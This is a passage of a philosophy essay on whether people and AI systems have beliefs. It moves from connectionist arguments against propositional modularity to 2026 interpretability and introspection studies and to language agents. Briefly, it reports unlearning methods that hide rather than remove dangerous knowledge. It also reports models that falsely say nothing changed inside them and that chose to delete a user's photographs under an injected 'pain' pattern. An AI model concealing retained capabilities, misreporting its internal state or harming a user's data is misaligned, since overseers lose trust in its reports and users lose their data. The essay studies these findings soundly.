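With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, news about the train produces 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and news about the hotel produces 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. We can divide each weight into a part for the train (0.5 and 0.5) and a part for the hotel (0.2 and −0.2). When the news is about the train, the hotel's parts contribute 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Both weights hold both pieces of information and both are active, but what the network has learned about the hotel doesn't affect the output. We could also remove what it has learned about the hotel by changing the weights to 0.5 and 0.5. News about the train would still produce 1, and news about the hotel would produce 0.

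Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that the causally separate parts of their model are not truly distributed. Someone could say the same about the two weights, because if we took the sum and the difference of the inputs as our units, the train and the hotel would have one unit each. This may be right about the word "distributed", but it doesn't save the original argument. Anyone who looked only at 0.7 and 0.3 would see numbers that each serve several facts, as Ramsey and colleagues did in Network A, and would miss the separation.

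The example works because the two patterns don't interfere. If news about the hotel were entered as (1, 0), the train's parts would also respond to it, with a value of 0.5. In Network A, the codes for dogs, cats and fish share digits, so its sixteen propositions may not be so neatly separable. We therefore have to investigate whether a network stores its facts separately, because we can't infer the answer from its use of the same weights for all of them.

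### Do beliefs have to be separate?

Dennett and Heil object to the other half of the argument, because they think folk psychology never required separate states. Someone who shares Dennett's view of belief can say that Clouseau believes the hotel has closed, since he would say so if asked and wouldn't try to book a room there, however his memory works. Frances Egan similarly argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionism's failure to vindicate folk psychology would not show that folk psychology is false.

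Alice is the difficult case for this view. Even if she went to see her assistant, she would have gone anyway to send her e-mails, so asking whether she would have gone without a given desire can't by itself distinguish the desire that moved her from one she had but didn't act on. Finer patterns may help, since we can ask whether she would have taken off her coat if her assistant had rung to cancel. But she might have kept it on because the call reminded her of the e-mails, and that wouldn't show why she had been going before the call.

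People often assume that such questions have answers. An employment tribunal may have to decide whether a manager dismissed a woman because she was often late or because she was pregnant, when he knew both. It would be strange to tell the tribunal that the question had no answer because both thoughts were stored in the same connections. So Ramsey and colleagues seem right that propositional modularity is part of folk psychology, but it doesn't follow that nothing can be a belief without it.

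Lycan expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information but has only a few of the properties we usually attribute to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that, on such a liberal view, we should say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. This comparison seems unfair because oxygen does almost the opposite of what phlogiston was meant to do. Chemists thought phlogiston left things when they burned, but oxygen combines with them. A distributed memory that led Clouseau to distrust the butler, and to say why, would still do most of what we expect of his beliefs.

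### A simulator with a list of beliefs

Barker's program, ProtoThinker, has exactly the kind of memory that Network A lacks, because it stores statements one by one.

In one conversation, Barker tells the program that Brown believes Smith is a banker, that Brown believes every banker is rich, and that Brown is intelligent. He then asks whether Brown believes that Smith is not poor. The program takes Brown's two beliefs as temporary premises, derives that no banker is poor and therefore that Smith is not poor, and answers yes. If it isn't told that Brown is intelligent, it reasons less far and answers that it can't tell. Another person, Green, has the same beliefs as Brown but also believes that Smith is not wealthy. The program finds the contradiction and doesn't answer whether Green thinks Smith is poor, on the assumption that Green would have adjusted his beliefs if he had thought that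 far.

ProtoThinker can display each premise it uses. If it took Clouseau's place, the display would show whether it had used the statement about the hotel or the one about the train. Propositional modularity is true of ProtoThinker because Barker built it that way.

Barker had trouble building the rival version, which was meant to predict people from a stored theory. He first tried to give it principles about belief, but principles with realistic exceptions were no use unless the program could work out the other person's inferences itself. For instance, a person who believes the premises will tend to accept the conclusion unless it conflicts with something else they believe, and the program has to do the reasoning to find such conflicts. So he gave the theory version its own copy of the inference rules. The copy took hundreds of times more computing resources than letting the program simulate,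 and he concluded that simulation is probably the simpler explanation of how people predict each other.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the theory version is really a simulator with a duplicate reasoner. A theory of a different design might need fewer resources. ProtoThinker also predicts only people's beliefs, not their desires or actions, so it doesn't test simulation theory's account of decisions.

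We can also use Network A for simulation, predicting how one copy will respond to "Cats have legs" by running another copy on the same input. The prediction is bound to be right, even if Ramsey and colleagues are correct that neither copy has a separate state for anything it has learned. So simulation can work without an explicit store of beliefs, as it did for Anna and Ben, as well as with one, as in Barker's program.

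Barker might reply that nobody can predict Brown this way without following the logical relations between Brown's beliefs, and that a network able to do so would probably have to contain a symbol-processing system. This was a reasonable guess in 2002. Large language models, which are networks with billions of weights, can now answer questions like the one about Brown in ordinary English. They learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and nobody gives them a list of beliefs or rules. That doesn't refute Barker, since they may have developed something like symbols during training, but researchers can now examine them to find out.

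### Neurons and facts in language models

Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to networks whose hidden units cannot readily be interpreted. Until recently, language models seemed to fit this description because many of their hidden units, or neurons, responded to apparently unrelated things. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons they studied, even by a generous measure.

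Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some neurons only seemed to do unrelated things. One that responds to the *Titanic* also appeared to respond to random text, until researchers noticed that the next word was "boat". Their tool had looked only at the preceding words. Other neurons acquire related jobs in training, like one that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on the weakest response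 included.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a larger model each time it processed text, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Another model, given a short description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have a few describable roles, not that every neuron has a single meaning.

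Even so, the number of active neurons may be very large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep if its error was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number per piece of text rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Many of those neurons must deal with grammar, style and the rest of the passage, so the figure doesn't measure how many a single fact requires. But it suggests that listing everything that contributed to a large model's answer would be hard.

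*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2026, deals with facts more directly. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a fixed set of numbers, scaled by its activation strength, to a running total that later layers use. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same neuron adds the word "John" when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

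Researchers also tried to make models get particular facts wrong. This usually meant changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact. The models reached a fact by several routes, which the researchers could follow.

These findings count against part of the 1990 argument. Hidden units in a trained network can stand for recognisable things. It also makes sense to ask whether one of them played a part in a particular answer, because researchers can switch it off and see whether the answer changes. But researchers have so far separated mostly concepts, and propositional modularity is about whole propositions. If the "John" neuron is part of what the model has stored about the Gospel, it is equally part of what the model has stored about cracking passwords. Language models are still rather like Network A, in which many of the same numbers served several propositions.

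### How far a readable neuron or an editable fact falls short of a belief

A neuron that stands for John or the *Titanic* is more like a word than a belief, because a belief can be true or false and "John" can't be either. To believe that John wrote the fourth Gospel, one has to connect John with the Gospel as its author and take that connection to be a fact. A model might produce the name while answering a quiz question or while writing a story in which an unreliable monk gives his opinion. The "John" neuron could be active in both cases, so its activity doesn't show that the model takes anything to be true.

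We might say the belief is the whole set of neurons that produce the answer. If we mean their activity, the belief would disappear when the model moves on to another subject, whereas people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. If we mean the weights, we still have to show that researchers could change the ones that hold this fact without affecting other facts.

Suppose researchers alter a model until it names Mark as the author of the fourth Gospel. If its belief has changed, it should give the same answer in French and conclude that one man wrote two Gospels, since it already attributes the second to Mark. If it does neither, they have changed too little, altering an answer but not a belief. They might also have changed too much, so that the model now gets the name of the password program wrong. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a change in one belief normally leads to changes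 in others, so the test should be whether the other changes are the ones that would follow if the new belief were true and the old one false.

Attempts to make models forget things show that a changed answer can be misleading. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it does worse on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If Henry stops telling people where the car keys are, he may have forgotten or may just be keeping quiet. To find out which, we would have to see whether he ever goes to the refrigerator for them.

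Henry's belief about the keys leads him to the refrigerator only if he also wants to drive somewhere, and none of these studies of neurons shows a stored fact combining with a separate desire to produce an action.

None of this shows that language models have no beliefs. Nobody thinks that one neuron in Clouseau's brain is his belief about the hotel, and Dennett would say we should look at what the model does. But the shortfall does show that researchers could identify the job of every neuron in a model and still disagree about whether the model believes anything.

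### What a network can show about people

Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if human memory works like Network A, people have no propositional attitudes. They thought it was too early to tell whether it does. Several critics, including Dennett, doubted that anyone could train such a network to handle even a few thousand propositions. Language models store vast numbers of facts in their weights, so that doubt no longer holds.

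Others objected that we can tell Henry where the keys are and he will remember, whereas a network would need a great deal of retraining to learn one new thing. Language models partly avoid this problem too, because they can use something we told them earlier in a conversation without any change to their weights. But they normally lose the information when the conversation is no longer part of their input, while Henry may still remember it next week.

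These successes show that a system can store and use a great deal of information without anybody giving it a separate entry for each fact, but not that people do the same. ProtoThinker and Network A could give the same answer about dogs and fur, and we couldn't tell from the answer how either had stored it. Language models also learn from far more text than anybody could read, by an algorithm that adjusts all the weights to reduce a measured error, and whether anything similar happens in the brain is a further question.

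Ramsey and colleagues note that their argument can be reversed. A person who is certain that she has beliefs, and who accepts that networks of this kind have none, can conclude that her memory is not such a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, both critics of connectionism, might have welcomed that conclusion. We can't tell from the networks which way to take the argument.

To find out, we would need evidence from people. A patient who had lost only one fact, as Henry had, would be good evidence that this fact had been separate from the others. But his doctors still wouldn't know whether his brain had stored the fact on its own, as ProtoThinker stores a sentence, or in connections shared with other facts, as the two weights stored the news about the hotel.

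## Studies that use the human case to predict and describe AI systems

Few chatbot users know anything about the model's weights, but they still have to guess what it will do, and the mind they know best is their own. Researchers have measured how far people predict an AI system's choices from their own, which tells us about the people. They have also tested how well beliefs describe what language models do, and checked models' reports about their internal states to see how often they are right and whether they depend on those states. In all of these studies, researchers take for granted the description of people in terms of beliefs and desires, so none of the studies can show that people have them.

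### Predicting a chatbot from oneself

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices for themselves, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, how many to stake on a bet, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then told them that a chatbot had answered the same problems on behalf of a human user, showed them its instructions, and asked them to predict its average answer to each problem and to one new one. Predictions within 10 per cent of the truth earned a small bonus. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to answer immediately without reasoning.

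People could go wrong in two ways. A person might expect the chatbot to choose as she would, which He and colleagues call self-projection, or as people generally do, which they call anthropomorphic projection. They put both into one formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ measures self-projection. The parameter r measures the share of the difference between the AI and the average person that people anticipate, so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. Someone who understood the chatbot perfectly would have ρ = 0 and r = 1, and the formula would give the AI's actual choice.

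When people had 100 tokens to share, they gave away 27.3 on average, while GPT-4o gave away 48.9. People predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.7, which is 4.4 tokens above the human average. The actual difference was 21.7 tokens, so r is about 0.20. To find ρ, the researchers compared people with one another. Everybody was predicting the same chatbot, so without self-projection, generous and stingy people would have made the same predictions on average. Instead, for each extra token that people gave, they predicted that the chatbot would give about 0.35 more. Across the nine problems, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and ρ from 0.15 to 0.49.

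One of these figures makes the participants' predictions look better than they were. Offered a 35 per cent chance of tripling their stake, participants staked 32 tokens on average and GPT-4o staked 12, but participants predicted that it would stake 36. He and colleagues calculate r from the sizes of the differences and ignore their direction, which gives 0.15. Keeping the direction, as the formula does, would give about −0.22. Participants had anticipated none of the difference, so the case for anthropomorphic projection is stronger than the published figure suggests.

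Rearranging the formula shows that, in the sharing problem, people's predictions give a weight of 0.35 to their own choice (ρ), 0.20 to the AI's (r), and 0.45 to the choice of the average person. If people simply started from their own choice and moved part of the way towards the AI's, ρ and r would add up to 1 instead of 0.55. In that case r would have to be 0.65, and people would have predicted about 41 tokens instead of 32. In every problem, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the sum of ρ and r lay entirely below 1, so He and colleagues could reject a weighted average of only those two choices.

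People seem to project a trait, such as generosity, onto the chatbot, and not just repeat their own remembered answers as predictions. The new problem, sharing 200 tokens, tests this because nobody had answered it for themselves. People who had been generous in the other sharing problems still predicted a generous chatbot. Their choices in those problems explained 10 to 18 per cent of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained at most 4 per cent.

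This looks like simulation, but we can't determine from the experiment whether it is. If participants just ran their own decision systems in the chatbot's place, they would predict their own choices, and ρ would be 1. If they simulated but made some allowance for the chatbot, ρ would be lower. But ρ might also be lower than 1 if they relied on a theory that most people are about as generous as they are and that chatbots copy people. The participants also predicted only choices, and someone can expect a chatbot to share its tokens without supposing that it wants to.

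He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict what human participants would choose. These predictions depended on people's own choices to a similar degree, but were on average much more accurate. That is what we would expect if predicting others from one's own case works only when they are similar to oneself. Frequent users of AI did not project noticeably less onto the chatbot than other people. The researchers think newer models may come closer to what people expect, which would make anthropomorphic projection less of a problem. They expect self-projection to last longer, since people with different tastes will keep making different predictions about the same answer. In their mathematical model, both kinds of projection lead people to delegate too many decisions to AI.

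### Do beliefs describe what language models do?

Dennett's test for beliefs was hard to apply to Anna, because anyone who predicted her behavior by treating her as rational might also have been simulating her. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies a similar test to language models, but its predictor is an equation, which has no decision system to run off-line.

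The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player was the werewolf in Werewolf (a game in which players with secret roles try to expose the werewolf among them), and whether one condition in a social science experiment produced a higher result than another. They used 500 cases of each kind and put each case to the model in 16 separate prompts. Three prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, as a number, on a scale or as a range. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote against the player.

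Twelve of the decisions came with stakes, which the researchers described in three equivalent ways. They might tell the model to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, tell it that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that won 4 points or lost 1. If the probability is p, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 20 per cent.

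Smolin and Wilder then supposed that for each case the model had a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They assumed that its chance of deciding to act rose with z:

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and β must be positive. The researchers fitted α and β for each prompt. If α were 2.77 and β were 2, for instance, the model would be equally likely to act or not when z was 0.2, because 2.77 + 2 × ln(0.25) = 0. It would then be following the instruction to act above 20 per cent. After fitting the equation on some cases, the researchers estimated z in new cases from the model's statements about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also predicted its statements from its decisions.

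For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results. With the most capable models, the equation also worked for subjects and ways of describing the stakes that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Answers to one plain question about probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction, but the strongest model showed almost no such difference.

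Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to think of highly capable models as having beliefs, but not necessarily early ones. They ranked the models by capability, so "early" mostly means weak. Elsewhere they suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though the models don't hold these directly as probabilities. The results support a difference of degree between weaker and more capable models, and they don't say how good a system's predictions must be before it has beliefs.

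The prompts with stakes resemble the devaluation experiments on rats. The facts of a case stay the same while the value of acting changes, and a capable model's decisions change accordingly, as we would expect if it estimated the facts separately from the stakes. But the stakes were in the prompt, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model wants anything of its own. Anna might also do well on it. The part of her that answers questions could estimate sensibly whether somebody was at the door, and accept sensible bets about it, while the mixed state a determined whether she got up. All 16 prompts posed questions to be answered, and Smolin and Wilder say researchers should next test more than one-off decisions.

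The researchers also asked what the beliefs should be attributed to. They had two models reason about the same case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So it may be better to attribute some beliefs to a model in the middle of a particular conversation than to the model in general.

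Smolin and Wilder warn that belief may work differently in language models, and that we shouldn't assume the models respond to evidence or apply what they know to new cases as people do. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They didn't give the 16 prompts to people. If the equation fitted people less well than it fits the strongest models, we could say that the models' beliefs are more orderly than ours, or that the description was never very accurate for people.

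### Can models report how they decide?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, so it seems to have used something that the records didn't contain. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the first model might have simulated itself, working out the answer it would give and then reporting a feature of that answer. The man who wondered what he would do about a burglar did much the same, and on Gordon's account he didn't have to inspect his own mental states. The review calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, since in another study models' judgements about grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked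 other models' probabilities.

*Self-Interpretability* describes an experiment similar to the one in which Morris and colleagues asked people about rental homes. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents shopping for a condo. Random weights on five features determined each agent's choices, and the weights never appeared in the training examples. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they would weigh each feature, which a model can't find out just by choosing a condo.

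The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their own choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, had almost no correlation with them. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below those for people choosing homes. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them. The researchers don't claim that the models were introspecting, because learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves in that way.

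Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed this process during the training of a larger open model. Early on, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was already 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. At first the model was like Anna, whose answers about the door do not show what makes her go there.

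Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. Across 32 pairs of models, the similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This is some evidence that an accurate report and the choice it describes have a common cause. But the researchers had built every accurate model on the later stage of training and every inaccurate one on the earlier stage, so other effects of longer training may explain part of the difference. A separate experiment gives their account some support. A smaller model reported its preferences much more accurately when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

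### Putting a thought into a model

In these experiments, researchers had to infer the state from the model's choices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, instead put a known state into a model. Lindsey recorded the model's activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented the word. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it noticed anything, and added the pattern to its activity while it processed the question.

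Claude Opus 4.1, one of the company's best models in 2025, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. To count as a success, it had to say it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and then name that word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable, that the setting is unnatural, and that the model may make up much of what it says about how an injected thought feels.

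Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of the models, Qwen, detected 54 per cent of injections at its best layer, but it never named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald think the models can tell that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who knew which stockings they preferred and made up a plausible reason. The detection result is also uncertain, because at one setting Qwen under injection said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, though it claimed to notice injected thoughts more often than that.

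According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), largely separate parts of a model detect an injected concept and identify it. The ability to detect injections came from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, one model claimed to notice injections about as often when there were none as when there were. Suppressing its tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. So a model's denial may reflect how its developers taught it to talk about itself. *Latent Introspection* (2026) complicates the claim that models detect only that something is wrong. In that study, researchers removed the injection before asking about it, and the answers still carried some information about which concept had been injected.

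Singh and colleagues doubt that such experiments show a model monitoring itself. They think introspection in the strong sense requires that a report depend on something an observer couldn't get from the input alone, and that the model represent its own states as its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed a certain level would report injections accurately, but it wouldn't represent anything about its own thinking.

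To test this, the researchers added trials in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had seemed able to detect injections often reported one here too. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to tell the two cases apart. This suggests that they detect that something is unusual, whatever the cause. A person can be aware of a strange mood without knowing whether a drug or bad news caused it, so the result counts mainly against the claim that the models detect injections as such.

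Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment about beliefs. Its designers gave models false claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the stored fact and the new claim competed inside the network. They sorted these measurements into three classes and asked the models to predict the class. The models were right between 42 and 54 per cent of the time, but simple classifiers that saw only the initial codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or slightly better. The models might have been judging from the names, without consulting any belief about France.

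### Which sentence changed?

Asking a model where a concept was injected into its activity avoids the problem that injection may simply make it say yes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or at none, and asked the model which place it was. Three models named the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The researchers had chosen the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the figures would probably be lower for other concepts. When they labelled the places with shuffled digits, one model claimed a change in 87 per cent of the trials without one.

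The answer also depends heavily on where in the network researchers make the change. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a model which of nine sentences they had altered. It was right 90 per cent of the time when they made the change in the first layer, and 38 per cent of the time when they made an equally strong one a few layers later. A simple classifier reading the model's activity could find the sentence 99 per cent of the time when the change was in the first layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a classifier found it 37 per cent of the time, against about 11 per cent by chance. The network's basic design therefore retains some information about the location, and a model that reports it may not be able to report anything else about itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*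 (2026) found a similar limit. Training on altered activity made models' reports depend more on the states they described, but the improvement didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

### A state that models don't report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models report a state that affects what they do. Other researchers had found a "pain direction", a pattern of activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Ferrara added this pattern to several open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. They almost never named pain more often than they did when they saw only their own altered answers. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active during the question made little difference.

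The pattern was still present, and a classifier could distinguish it from the pattern for sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy. After some training, the smaller models reported it without error on new tasks. It also influenced decisions. Between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model chose to delete the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain pattern and in 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness pattern.

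Whether the models' reports were wrong depends partly on whether "pain" is the right name for the state. When Ferrara had models complete neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" under the pattern, the completions often included words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never mentioned physical pain. The researchers who named the pattern took the label from how people write about pain, so a model may be right not to call the state pain. But the unmodified models nearly always said that nothing had changed, which was false whatever we call the state.

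## What follows for AI beliefs if the human template is wrong

Researchers who want to know whether they can trust a language model sometimes treat it much as they would a person. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how they attribute plausible mental states to the system and use them to change what it does. This strategy relies on the human case in several ways, and a mistake about our own minds would undermine some of these more than others.

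### What we use the human case for

The concept of belief comes from people, who applied the word to one another long before chatbots existed. People are also the standard case, because someone who doubts that a model has beliefs usually points to something it does that people wouldn't. An observer can also predict a model's behavior by simulating it in her own mind, as people may do when they guess how generous a chatbot will be.

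Misunderstanding ourselves harms prediction least. Ben predicts Anna correctly although he is wrong about why either of them goes to the door, and a better explanation wouldn't improve his predictions. He would have trouble predicting an AI system that made decisions differently from him, but that could happen even if he understood himself perfectly.

The comparison with people is more vulnerable, because critics often compare AI systems with how we see ourselves instead of how we behave. A model might give an event a probability of 60 per cent and then refuse a bet on it at 2:1. Critics have cited such inconsistencies to argue that models lack beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder point out that people are inconsistent in the same ways. If we are less coherent than we think, these critics are holding models to a standard that people don't meet either.

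Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give a similar example. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer even to a version in which the mother had died, and some users concluded that they couldn't reason. But people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily say two, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Ark.

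Researchers can partly repair the comparison by giving people the same tests as the models. They would still have to decide which human features a believer must have, and measuring people more carefully can't settle that. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. On one account, part of having a belief is feeling uncomfortable when the evidence goes against it. On Dennett's account, beliefs require so little that a chess computer might have some.

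If we are wrong about our own minds, the concept of belief could be affected most, though how much depends on what makes something a belief. If "belief" means whatever state people are in when we normally say they believe something, then people can't lack beliefs. Anna's state *a* might be a belief, and a machine would have beliefs only if it had states like hers. If "belief" means a state that fits our description of belief, people might have no beliefs, and a machine might have some.

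### Four combinations

The table uses "belief-desire structure" in the second sense. Anna lacks one in this sense because her inner states, though separate, don't divide into how she takes things to be and how she wants them to be.

| | The AI system has a belief-desire structure | The AI system lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| **People have one** | Talk of beliefs and desires can be true of both. | Such talk can be true of people, but is at best a useful fiction about the system. |
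| **People lack one** | Such talk can be true of the system, but not of the people who invented it. | Such talk is false of both, though they may lack the structure in different ways. |

Most arguments about AI beliefs assume that humans have beliefs. The dispute is over whether models are enough like us to have them too.

If neither people nor the system had the structure, Ben might still be unable to predict the system from his own case. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we need to know a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. For example, it matters whether a system believes that lenders often refuse members of some group or has this as a goal. But suppose a bank trains a model to predict its past lending decisions, then lets the prediction decide new applications. A single number in the model both predicts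 a refusal and brings it about. This number is as hard to classify as Anna's *a*, yet nothing in Ben works like it, because his mixed states are about knocks and company.

Machines might have beliefs even if people don't, absurd as that sounds, because engineers can build something that fits a mistaken description of something else. Suppose people had once thought that birds had small propellers under their feathers, and engineers who accepted this had built flying machines with propellers. The machines would have propellers even though no bird did. In the same way, some AI developers have built systems that fit our description of ourselves.

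### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which are programs built around a language model. The program keeps files in ordinary English that record what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each resident starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the resident's observations to a list of memories. It uses the language model to rate the memories' importance, pick out the relevant ones, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day.

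One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round inviting everyone in town, asked what they would like to do there, and changed its plans to suit them. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

Fodor held that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must have contents that can be true or false, or fulfilled or not; they must cause things; and most common-sense claims about beliefs and desires must be true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the states of language agents meet all three. English sentences have contents, the sentences in an agent's files affect what it does, and we can predict what it will do by reading them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought, and that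 it is English.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the builders of language agents used folk psychology as a design. In Toon's story, Jones tells his people to treat one another as if they had notebooks and shopping lists inside them, while making clear that they don't. A language agent does contain written notes and lists of this kind.

Now suppose that people lack a belief-desire structure and that somebody builds an agent to look after a front door. Its files contain "Nobody has knocked today" and "You want to greet every visitor". It has had no visitors for a week. If Ben predicts its behavior by simulation, he imagines a week without company, his *a* rises to 1, and with *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.25 his total is again 0.65. He predicts that the agent will go to the door, but it stays put. If he instead reads the two sentences and reasons that something which thinks nobody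 is there has no reason to go, he correctly predicts that it will stay. This reverses Anna's case, where simulation worked although the talk of beliefs was false.

If somebody knocks next door and the agent wrongly records a visitor, we can replace that sentence without changing the one that states its goal of greeting people. The agent should then stop going to the door but be just as ready to greet the next visitor. It would pass the tests that psychologists devised for rats because its builders stored facts and goals separately.

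It isn't clear that such an agent has beliefs. A sentence in a file does nothing until the language model reads it. Whether the model treats "You want to greet every visitor" as a goal to pursue or as a line in a story depends on what it learned in training, which nobody wrote down as sentences. The agent also assumes many things that aren't in its files, such as that visitors usually stand outside. So it is partly like Barker's program, which had a list of statements, and partly like the small network, which used the same weights for every fact. If beliefs have to be separate from one another, the agent may have beliefs about today's visitors but none about what a visitor is.

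Even a very simple device may have a belief-desire structure. A thermostat set to 70 degrees in a room at 60 has one state for how warm the room is and another for how warm it should be. If these states have contents at all, the thermostat has a simple version of the structure, which Anna lacks if eliminativism is right. Few of us would conclude that it has more of a mind than she does. Anna can recognise her landlord's knock, dread it and wonder whether the rent is due, even if her inner states don't divide into beliefs and desires as we supposed. So if machines had this structure and people lacked it, it wouldn't follow that machines understood more than we do.

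Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some theories of belief would exclude language agents. If belief requires a disposition to have conscious experiences, the agents may be borderline cases at best. Psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in the best scientific theory of human thinking, and they may deny that agents have beliefs because their internal workings are so different from ours. But if people lack a belief-desire structure, that theory would contain no beliefs as we ordinarily describe them. Psychofunctionalism would then have the odd consequence of excluding the agents even though they fit the ordinary description and we don't.

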